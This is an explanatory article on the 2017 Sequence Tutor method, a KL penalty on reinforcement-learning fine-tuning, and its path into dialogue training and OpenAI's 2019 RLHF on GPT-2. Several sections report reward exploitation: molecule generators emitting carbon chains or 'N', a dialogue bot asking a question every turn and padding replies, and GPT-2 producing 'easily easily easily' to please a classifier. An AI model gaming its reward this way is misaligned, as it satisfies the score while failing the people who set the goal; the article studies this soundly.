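# Sequence Tutor (2017): Fine-Tuning with a KL Penalty and Its Path into RLHF

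## The method: maximise a reward while staying close to a pretrained model

Sequence Tutor fine-tunes neural networks that generate sequences, such as melodies, text or the strings of characters that encode molecules. It starts with a network trained to imitate a body of data, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical score. The method subtracts a penalty from this score, and the penalty grows as the network drifts from its original behaviour. Natasha Jaques and five co-authors published the method in 2017, and OpenAI used the same penalised objective two years later to train language models from human preferences.

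Jaques began the work as an intern with Magenta, the group at Google Brain that applied machine learning to music, and the first version appeared on arXiv in November 2016. Magenta's announcement called the algorithm "RL Tuner" and mentioned a workshop at that year's NIPS conference. *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) presented the music work at another workshop, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Toulon in April. The full paper, renamed *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), followed in August at the International Conference on Machine Learning, with two more authors and molecule generation as a second application.

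### Prediction alone, reward alone

A sequence model of this kind produces one token at a time. A token is the smallest unit the model handles, such as a note in a melody or a character or word in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the data. To compose something new, the model samples a token, appends it to the sequence and uses the longer sequence to predict the next token.

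Such networks tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic. Magenta illustrated the drift with a passage from a character-level network that Alex Graves had trained on Wikipedia. The spelling is correct and the grammar mostly correct, but a single paragraph moves from half sisters to submarines to Tuscany. Repetition is easy to find in dialogue. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two chatbots trained on film subtitles talk to each other, and one conversation got stuck with both sides repeating "See you later".

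The way the network is trained is part of the cause. During training it only continues real sequences, but in use it continues its own output. An early mistake therefore gives it a context unlike any in the training data, which leads to more mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also objected that the usual training loss works one word at a time, so it doesn't measure the quality of the whole sequence.

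Reinforcement learning can train a model based on properties of the whole sequence. The state is the sequence so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward is a number computed from the result, such as a point for staying in key. The policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible next token a probability. The reward need not be differentiable, so it can be computed by any rule a programmer can write down.

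Training on a reward alone also has problems. A network with random weights rarely produces anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge in a reasonable time from a random start, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words. If the policy does learn, it learns to maximise the reward as written. A few rules of counterpoint describe music poorly, and Magenta wanted to keep the network from settling on a simple tune that scored well. This was later called reward exploitation, which means scoring well on the stated reward with outputs that its designers did not want.

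A mild case appears in Ranzato and colleagues' results on summarising news. They used two automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE-2, both of which count runs of words that an output shares with a reference text. Training the pretrained network on ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. When they trained on BLEU instead, ROUGE-2 still rose, to 15.1, so the loss is not inevitable, but nothing in the ROUGE-2 reward prevented it.

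### What earlier work did with the pretrained model

By 2016 it was common to pretrain a network on data and then switch to reinforcement learning. Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER algorithm makes the switch gradually. At first it applies reinforcement learning only to the last two or three tokens of each sequence and ordinary prediction training to the rest. It then extends reinforcement learning to earlier tokens in steps until it covers the whole sequence. After that, only the network's earlier training ties it to the data.

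Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, also began from a pretrained network. They added a second one, the critic, to estimate how good the finished output would be for each candidate next token. The policy tended to collapse onto single choices, after which the gradient vanished and learning stalled. Mixing some ordinary prediction training back in, with a weight of 0.1, helped: on one version of a spelling-correction task the error rate fell from 17.24 to 16.65 per cent. But that remedy needs a correct answer for every input. A spelling corrector has one, and a composer does not. (Dzmitry Bahdanau later became one of the two authors who joined the Sequence Tutor paper.)

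The nearest predecessor is the dialogue system of Li and colleagues. Half the weight in their reward went to a coherence term, and part of that term was the log probability of the reply under the pretrained model, divided by the reply's length. They included it to stop the policy from earning high rewards with ungrammatical or incoherent replies. Their reward therefore pulled the policy towards the pretrained model before Jaques's work did, though only as one heuristic among several. They did not specify what policy this pull should produce or how much variety should survive.

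### KL control

That account existed already in control theory. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a prior distribution $p$ over the next token $a$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} .$$

The KL divergence is the average of log policy probability minus log prior probability over the policy's own samples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the prior gives a note probability 0.1 and the policy always plays it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

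The order of the two distributions matters because the average is taken over the policy's samples. The divergence is large when the policy produces outputs that are rare under the prior, and fairly small when it just stops producing some of the prior's outputs. For example, a policy that drops outputs holding half of the prior's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

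In KL control, an agent maximises reward minus its KL divergence from a given prior behaviour. Emanuel Todorov introduced this class of problems in 2006 and 2007. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, called them KL control problems and showed that solving one amounts to probabilistic inference. The optimal distribution over future trajectories is the prior distribution times the exponential of the negative cost, rescaled to sum to one. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, developed a related formulation and used it to derive reinforcement-learning algorithms that need no model of the environment.

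The solutions are typically mixtures of actions. In one of Kappen and colleagues' examples, a tower of four blocks on a ring of four positions has to move to the opposite side. Left and right are equally good first moves, and the optimal policy gives them equal probability. The prior simply chooses a stack at random, then moves its top block left, right or nowhere with equal probability.

Jaques and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with a neural network that had learned its probabilities from data. This is the paper's main conceptual addition. Because the network already produces passable melodies, the reward only has to correct what is wrong with them, rather than specify nearly everything about good behaviour as it would with a uniform prior.

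### The objective and its optimum

Write $s_t$ for the sequence so far at step $t$, $r$ for the reward and $p$ for the pretrained network's probabilities. The objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c}-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c$ is the weight on the KL penalty, which later papers write as beta, so a larger $c$ pulls the policy more strongly towards the prior. It is easy to read the wrong way round because it divides the reward. Multiplying the whole expression by $c$, which is positive, does not change which policy is best and gives, in short form, $\mathbb{E}[r]-c\,\mathrm{KL}$.

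Only the ratio of reward to $c$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $c$, and a value of $c$ means little without the scale of the rewards. Current software still has this setting. For its Tinker library, Thinking Machines lists 0.01 as a light penalty and 0.1 or more as a strong one, with a default of zero.

The KL term splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p(a|s)]+H(\pi).$$

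The log-prior term behaves like an ordinary reward. To compute it, one runs the frozen pretrained network on the policy's output and takes the log probabilities, without needing a reference answer. The policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$, measures how spread out its choices are and acts as a bonus for variety.

For a single choice of token the best policy has a closed form. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\frac{r(a)}{c}+\log p(a)-\log \pi(a)\Big].$$

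Define a candidate policy by reweighting the prior,

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/c}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/c},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(a)/c+\log p(a)=\log\pi^*(a)+\log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the expression collapses to $J(\pi)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum and $\log Z$ is its value. This is Kappen's result for a single step, with reward in place of minus cost.

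Suppose the next note can be one of three, with the prior probabilities and rewards in the table.

| Note | Prior probability | Reward | Optimum at c = 0.5 | Optimum at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

At $c=0.5$ the factors $e^{r/c}$ are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.70, 1.48 and 5.46, and dividing these by their sum, 7.64, gives the column in the table. The expected reward rises from 0.4 under the prior to 1.62, with a divergence of about 1.21 nats from the prior. At $c=2$ the factors are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the policy stays within about 0.07 nats of the prior and the expected reward rises only to 0.67.

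Without the entropy term, the objective is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy always plays the note with the highest $r/c+\log p$. At $c=0.5$ the three values are −0.36, 0.39 and 1.70, and the policy always plays the third note. At $c=2$ they are −0.36, −1.11 and −1.30, and it always plays the first, as it would with no reward. Changing $c$ now makes the policy switch abruptly from one note to another instead of shifting probability gradually, and at every setting the variety in the data is lost. Rawlik and colleagues had proved the general result that, if only deterministic policies are allowed, the KL problem becomes an ordinary control problem with minus the log prior added to the cost.

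Since appending a given token to a sequence always has the same result, the formula extends to whole sequences when later steps count as much as earlier ones. The best policy then generates each sequence with probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{R/c}$, where $R$ is the sequence's total reward. The melody model chooses among 38 events at each step, which gives more than $10^{31}$ possible melodies of twenty steps. Computing the normalising constant $Z$ directly is therefore infeasible, so the policy has to be learned from samples.

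### Three ways to learn the policy

Jaques and colleagues built on Q-learning. A Q-function gives the total reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-network, which approximates the Q-function, takes the sequence so far and outputs a value for each possible next token. After each step, the algorithm computes a target equal to the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's value for the chosen token.

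Training uses three networks that start from the same pretrained weights. The Q-network learns, while a target network supplies the estimates of future value. The target network's weights follow those of the Q-network slowly, so that the targets do not jump with every update. The third network is the prior model, which the paper calls the Reward RNN (recurrent neural network). It stays frozen and only supplies $\log p$. As Magenta explained, the algorithm also stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive notes are too similar to learn from in order. The three algorithms can reuse old steps because they are off-policy, meaning they can learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose.

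The algorithms differ in their targets. With $s'$ for the next state and $a'$ for a possible next action, they are:

- Q-learning with a log-prior reward: $\;\log p(a|s)+\dfrac{r}{c}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$
- Generalised Ψ-learning (psi-learning): $\;\log p(a|s)+\dfrac{r}{c}+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{\Psi(s',a')}$
- G-learning: $\;\dfrac{r}{c}+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}p(a'|s')\,e^{G(s',a')}$

Plain Q-learning with the extra reward is the simplest of the three methods, but it solves the problem without the entropy term. Magenta acknowledged this and gave it as the reason for trying the other two.

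Ψ-learning restores the entropy by replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a soft maximum that also counts the lower-valued tokens. In the three-note example at $c=0.5$, the hard maximum is 1.70 and the soft one is 2.03, which is the $\log Z$ of the derivation above. The corresponding policy chooses each token with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi}$. The algorithm adapts one by Rawlik and colleagues, which uses each new policy as the prior for the next round, so that the expected cost keeps falling and the original prior gradually loses its influence. Sequence Tutor keeps the original prior fixed because the method is meant to preserve it.

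G-learning, introduced by Roy Fox, Ari Pakman and Naftali Tishby, leaves the log prior out of the learned function. The policy adds it back when selecting tokens, choosing each with probability proportional to $p\,e^{G}$.

The last two are the same method in different coordinates. Substitute $\Psi(s,a)=\log p(a|s)+G(s,a)$ into the Ψ-learning equation:

$$\log p(a|s)+G(s,a)=\log p(a|s)+\frac{r}{c}+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{\log p(a'|s')+G(s',a')} .$$

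The term $\log p(a|s)$ cancels, leaving the G-learning equation. The policies are also the same, since $e^{\Psi}=p\,e^{G}$. With exact values for every state, the two methods would therefore reach the same optimum.

Neural networks only approximate these values, so their initial weights matter. Li and colleagues had avoided Q-learning because a Q-function estimates future reward, which can differ by orders of magnitude from a pretrained language model's outputs, making pretrained weights a bad starting point. The log-prior term partly addresses this problem. If the reward is zero everywhere, $\Psi=\log p$ solves the Ψ-learning equation exactly, because the probabilities of the next token sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. A pretrained network already computes that solution once its outputs are normalised, so training only has to add the effect of the reward.

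For G-learning the corresponding solution is $G=0$, and pretrained weights are far from it. A G-network that starts from them already has the prior in its outputs, and the policy multiplies by the prior again, so the initial policy is proportional to the prior squared. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would start training at about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, making the most common note more dominant than it was in the data. G-learning was the weakest of the three methods in the melody experiments.

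## The 2017 experiments: melodies and molecules

The pretrained melody model was a small recurrent network with one layer of 100 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, which are designed to carry information across many steps. Jaques and colleagues trained it on single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a file format that stores notes rather than sound. They divided time into sixteenth notes. At each step, the model picked one of 38 events: start one of 36 pitches, end the current note, or do nothing, which let a note or rest continue. For example, an eighth-note D followed by an eighth-note rest takes four steps: start D, do nothing, end the note, do nothing.

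The network correctly predicted the next event 92 per cent of the time on melodies held out from training. This is less impressive than it sounds because, on such a fine grid, the correct answer is probably often "do nothing". When the network composed on its own, 63.3 per cent of its notes were in excessively repeated runs.

### A reward from a counterpoint textbook

The reward followed rules from Robert Gauldin's *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*. It favoured melodies that stay in one key, begin on the key's home note (the tonic), move mostly in small steps, and follow a large leap with movement back the other way. The highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. The reward also favoured motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes, and favoured them more if they were repeated later. It penalised playing a note more than four times in a row,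 as well as melodies that closely resembled themselves one, two or three beats later. Jaques and colleagues did not claim that these rules were complete or particularly interesting.

The reward function subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note and added 3 points at the end of the melody for a unique highest or lowest note. The authors set the penalty weight $c$ to 0.5 because they thought the resulting melodies sounded best. Dividing by $c$ turns these rewards into −200 and 6. In the reweighting formula, −200 multiplies a note's probability by $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which effectively bans excessive repetition however likely the note is under the prior. A reward of 6 multiplies the probability by about 400, which a large enough difference in prior probability can still outweigh.

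The discount factor was also 0.5, so a reward five steps ahead counts for about 3 per cent of its value, and one a full bar (16 steps) ahead for about 0.0015 per cent. Training therefore only approximates the undiscounted objective of KL control and gives very little weight to structure longer than a few notes. The 3 points for a unique highest note are worth about 0.01 eight steps before the end. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement on this rule to the small reward, but the discount probably mattered too.

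The researchers trained a model with each of the three algorithms for a million iterations. For comparison, they trained a fourth model from the same pretrained weights, but its reward used only the music rules and left out the prior.

### What changed in the melodies

To measure how well the models followed the rules, the authors generated 100,000 melodies from the pretrained model and from each of the three models tuned with the prior.

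| Measure | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes off key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
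| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Repetition almost disappeared, and most notes now belonged to a motif. These changes overlap, since a bar that repeats one note cannot contain the three different notes a motif requires. Repeated motifs stayed very rare, accounting for only about one note in 900 even in the best model. The training therefore largely fixed the repetition but did little about the other complaint against such networks, that their output wanders without larger structure.

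Every row of the table measures something the reward function targeted, so the improvements don't show whether the models kept what they had learned from real songs. To check this, Jaques and colleagues tracked the average log probability that the frozen prior gave to each model's notes. For the model trained on reward alone, it fell to −3.65, a probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38. They described this as essentially a random policy with respect to the prior. That description is loose, because notes picked at random would score even lower under a prior that concentrates its probability on a few events, but −3.65 is still far below the pretrained network's average of about −0.25 on real melodies. All three models with the prior in their objective scored above −3.65, and G-learning scored highest.

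This is evidence that the prior term kept the models closer to the data, but the measure is incomplete. Log probability is only half of the KL penalty, and Sequence Tutor does not report the other half, entropy. A model that plays the same few likely notes in every melody can score very well. The pretrained network strongly favoured repeated notes, so a high score may partly reflect the repetition that the training was meant to remove.

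G-learning's melodies were off key far more often than those of the other two methods. G-learning and Ψ-learning share the same optimum, so the gap between them must come from training. The objective doesn't favour off-key notes either, since the prior almost never produced them and the reward penalised them. Jaques and colleagues suggested that G-learning's melodies repeated notes because the method mixes the network's output directly with the prior. But the best Ψ-policy contains the same prior factor, so this explains the repetition only if the G-network failed to learn values that compensate for that factor. If it did fail, one reason may be its poor starting point, where the prior was in effect counted twice.

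### The listener study

The authors then collected 192 ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who chose which of two randomly selected melodies they preferred. The melodies came from the pretrained model and the three models tuned with the prior. (The paper gives 92 comparisons per model, although 192 pairs spread over four models average 96.) Listeners rated all three tuned models significantly above the pretrained one (p < 0.001). They also preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, but the difference between Q-learning and Ψ-learning was not significant.

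The study shows that tuning with these rules made the melodies more pleasing, but it can't separate the benefit of the penalty from that of the rules because listeners never rated the model trained on reward alone. The pretrained model was also easy to beat. Forbidding a fifth repeat during sampling would have removed its most obvious fault without reinforcement learning, but the authors did not test this baseline.

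Q-learning with a log-prior reward did as well as Ψ-learning, which implements full KL control. This is awkward for the theory, since the Q-learning variant leaves out the entropy term. One likely reason for the tie is that the authors sampled notes from the trained Q-network with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, although the Q-learning objective implies always playing the highest-valued note. Ψ-learning samples in the same way, so the two policies differed only in how they had valued future notes, and the discount halved that difference at every step. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the entropy term matters.

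*MusicRL*, a 2024 paper on training music generators from human preferences, criticizes rule-based rewards like Sequence Tutor's as complex, limited to particular kinds of music and only partly in line with what people like.

### Molecules written as text

The second experiment used SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, and brackets and digits mark branches and rings. "CCO" is ethanol, and "c1ccccc1" is benzene, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. A string is invalid if it opens a ring or bracket and never closes it. A network can learn SMILES as it would any other text, and researchers still apply reinforcement learning to it character by character, as in *TSSR* (2026).

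Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 2.85 for this task, which is not directly comparable with the 0.5 used for melodies because the rewards differ. Tuning raised the share of valid strings from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent, so nearly two thirds of the output still did not describe a molecule. The paper attributes the results to Ψ-learning in the text but labels the column Q in the results table, so it is unclear which algorithm produced them.

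Much of the trouble with validity came from Sequence Tutor's prior, which produced mostly invalid strings. This limited how useful a penalty for leaving the prior could be. In *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) at AstraZeneca trained a much larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units, on 1.5 million molecules. Before any reinforcement learning, 94 per cent of its strings were valid.

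The chemical properties moved in different directions. The average logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between a substance's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, and its concentration in water, so the typical molecule's preference for octanol grew about 140-fold. A higher logP is not always better, because the rule of five, the earliest drug-likeness rule covered in *Current Trends and Challenges in Drug-Likeness Prediction*, allows a maximum of 5.

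The molecules also became easier to synthesise. *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009) introduced the usual score for this, which runs from 1 (easy) to 10 (very difficult). It favours molecules made of fragments common in a large chemical database, and penalises size, complicated ring systems and atoms whose bonds can have several arrangements in space. On 40 test molecules, it agreed closely with the average judgement of nine chemists. But it measures only how easy a molecule is to make, so a simple, useless molecule can score very well.

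Drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 on the QED scale, which runs from 0 to 1, although the introduction to *Sequence Tutor* lists it among the improvements. QED, introduced in *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs* (2012), compares eight properties of a molecule, including its weight and logP, with their distribution in known drugs. It combines the eight results in a geometric mean, so one unusual property can lower the whole score. The paper also warns that simple drug-likeness rules can encourage chemists to push properties towards the permitted limits, a description that fits the rise in logP.

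### Carbon chains

In earlier runs, the model output "N" repeatedly or produced long carbon chains such as "CCCCC". Both are valid, since "N" alone is ammonia and "CCCCC" is pentane. Jaques and colleagues manually added penalties for these outputs to the reward before obtaining the reported results. Olivecrona and colleagues noted that even then, the model could exploit the reward with unrealistically simple molecules.

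Sequence Tutor attributes the carbon chains to the reward for logP. In a later interview on the podcast TalkRL, Jaques gave a different example, saying that optimising only for ease of synthesis leads to long carbon chains that are useless as drugs. Both explanations are plausible, because longer chains dissolve better in octanol and have no rings, which would make synthesis harder.

The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this kind of output, but it depends only on how probable an output is under the prior. Carbon is the most common atom in the training molecules apart from hydrogen, which SMILES usually omits, so a model that adds another carbon incurs only a small penalty at each step. As a rough indication, the network of Olivecrona and colleagues started about 74 per cent of its strings with carbon and 7 per cent with nitrogen.

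Short strings are also easily valid, since they have no rings or brackets to close, and they have fewer characters to lower their log probability. Olivecrona and colleagues' network gave the painkiller celecoxib a log probability of −12.7, or about 1 in 330,000. If that network stopped after an initial "N" only once in a thousand times, the string "N" would have a log probability of about −9.6, or 1 in 15,000, making it some 20 times as likely as celecoxib. Although complex molecules as a group are common under the prior, each one is rare. At $c=2.85$, a reward about 27 points above that of the other molecules would be enough to make "N" half of the output.

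### A test with and without the prior

Olivecrona and colleagues compared training with and without the prior, which the listener study had not done. They trained models to generate molecules without sulphur, giving a score of 1 for a valid string without it, 0 for an invalid string and −1 for one with sulphur. One model learned from this score alone, and another from the score plus the log prior. In their own method, the target for the log probability of each whole string was its log prior plus its score times a constant $\sigma$, and they trained the network to reduce the squared difference from that target. Apart from the normalising constant, this target is the optimum of KL control, with $\sigma$ in place of $1/c$.

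| Average over sulphur-free molecules, except first row | Prior | Reward alone | Reward plus log prior | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Calculated logP | 3.36 | 11.3 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

With the reward alone, the model wrote strings made mostly of "C". Adding the log prior stopped this, but the model settled on small, simple molecules that had both a good score and a high prior probability. Only the third method removed the sulphur and kept the other properties close to those of the prior. This result is much stronger evidence for matching a whole distribution than the melody study. It also shows what can go wrong without the entropy term, although Olivecrona and colleagues found that adding an entropy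 bonus to the log-prior method made it worse at producing valid strings.

The sulphur task was easy, since two thirds of the prior's molecules already satisfied it. With $\sigma$ at 15 and a reward for similarity to celecoxib, the third method was producing mostly celecoxib itself after 200 training steps. Olivecrona and colleagues then removed celecoxib and its close relatives from the training data and tried again. This time celecoxib and a version without one methyl group each made up about a third of the output. The second molecule was less similar to the target, so its weighted reward was about 3.9 nats lower, but its log probability under the new prior was 4.0 nats higher. These differences almost cancel, so the formula predicts nearly equal shares, and the method was working as intended even though most of the variety was gone.

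## From music rules to human preferences: dialogue and GPT-2 in 2019

Music rules and chemical scores can be written as formulas, but nobody has a formula for a good conversation. In 2019 two teams kept Sequence Tutor's penalised objective but based the reward on human feedback. Jaques, then finishing a doctorate at MIT, trained chatbots on how people responded to them. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on people's choices between texts.

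### Chatbots trained on people's reactions

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They computed most of the reward from what the user did next. The reward rose with positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed and laughter, which they measured by counting the "ha"s. It also rose when the bot's reply was close in meaning to the user's message, and when the bot asked a question.

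The objective was the same as in 2017, but the bots now had to learn offline, from this fixed batch of exchanges, so that the researchers could test them before release. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its targets use the maximum over next tokens, and offline learning makes this worse. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, most choices never occur in the batch, so their estimates are little better than guesses, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. An offline bot cannot correct the error by trying the token.

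The KL penalty helps because it penalizes tokens that are improbable under the pretrained model. The policy then stays mostly among replies that resemble the data, where the value estimates are more reliable. In the melody experiments the penalty had only preserved what the model had learned about music, but in dialogue it also limited the effect of errors in the value estimates.

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the bots and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. Out of a possible total of 35, with a minimum of 5, KL control with Ψ-learning scored 14.67 and plain batch Q-learning scored 11.91. Without the KL penalty, the Q-learning bot exploited the reward by asking a question every turn and using its full limit of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?".

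The tuned bots drew more positive reactions from people than the pretrained model did, but a footnote reports that their quality ratings were no better. The paper attributes this to the rewards, which did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

The follow-up's results were even less favourable. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used about three times as much data, 45,179 pairs, and 80 new raters. This time the results table included the pretrained model, which outscored every bot in the main comparison.

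| Total rating, from 5 to 35 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | no figure | 16.03 |
| Batch Q-learning, no penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| KL control, Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL control, Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The largest gap was in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the two KL-control bots scored 2.65 and 2.30. The tuned bots repeated themselves more, a fault that the music rules had removed from the melodies. Yet the Ψ-learning bot was the best at drawing positive reactions, so the training had improved what it targeted. On TalkRL, Jaques joked about "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train", whose policy had collapsed into a narrow range of polite, cheerful behaviour.

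In theory, the entropy part of the penalty should have kept the bots' conversations more varied, but Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small dataset had narrowed them to a few kinds that had earned high rewards. The two studies also have conflicting results on whether Ψ-learning beats Q-learning with a log-prior reward, though the differences are within the margins of error. As with the melodies, there is no clear evidence that the more principled algorithm gave better results.

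Both dialogue studies show that the KL penalty works better than no penalty when the reward is easy to exploit, but neither shows that the whole procedure improves a chatbot.

### OpenAI's version: comparisons, a reward model and PPO

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues credited earlier work for their penalty: "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019), we use a KL constraint". They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

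The process begins with human comparisons. The model writes four continuations of the same passage, and a labeller picks the best. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number $r$ for each text. Training adjusts it so that

$$P(\text{labeller picks option } b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

fits the choices that labellers made. Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained reward models on comparisons in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), but for simulated robots and Atari games.

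The last step is reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO generates new texts with the current policy, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, lowers the probability of the rest, and limits how far each update can move the policy. The score is the penalised reward

$$R=r-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\rho(y|x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the policy's text, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the prior model. Averaged over the policy's own texts, this is Sequence Tutor's objective in the form $\mathbb{E}[r]-c\,\mathrm{KL}$, with $\beta$ in place of $c$.

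Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the prior's texts, which gives $\beta$ a more definite meaning. With the $\beta=0.1$ they used for news summaries, making a summary a thousand times as likely as it was under the prior incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.7 standard deviations of the original reward. They also set the discount factor to 1, so the last word of a text counts as much as the first. The closed-form optimum for whole sequences therefore applies exactly, which it did not for the melodies because their discount factor was 0.5.

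"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) gives three purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style, leaving the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The second purpose matters more with a learned reward than with a written rule. Sequence Tutor's function could count repeated notes in any melody. A reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty in the dialogue study protected estimates of future value in much the same way. The other remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's texts and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found this important for summarisation but unnecessary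 for style.

### A fixed distance instead of a fixed weight

Training runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the prior, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the authors therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\frac{d}{d^*}-1.$$

Here $d$ is the current divergence and $d^*$ the target, and the authors clipped $e$ to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

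If the divergence is 10 per cent above the target, $\beta$ grows by 1 per cent. Clipping limits each change to 2 per cent, so doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 updates. In *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert traces the idea to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved its penalty weight to keep the divergence near a target. However, that penalty measured the distance from the policy's previous version, while Ziegler and colleagues measured it from a fixed prior.

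The KL targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is only about 0.4 per token, but over the whole continuation it means that fine-tuning selects quite narrowly from what the prior could already write. A policy would reach 10 nats by keeping only a set of continuations that together had 1/22,000 of the prior's probability.

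### What the penalty preserved

Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one for 88 per cent of passages in the happy style and 86 per cent in the descriptive style. Tuning on 20,000 comparisons gave about the same result. In 77 per cent of cases, labellers also preferred the model trained on their choices to one trained with a classifier of product reviews in place of human judgement.

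Another experiment used the classifier because its reward was known exactly. It trained a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and estimated the best possible reward at each divergence by reweighting a large number of the prior's texts. After two million training texts, the policy was still clearly short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula describes the optimum that training approaches, but a real run may stop well before reaching it.

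Without the KL penalty, the model trained on the classifier produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". An entropy bonus alone did not help, because a policy can increase its entropy by producing more varied nonsense. The log-prior term was therefore essential in this test.

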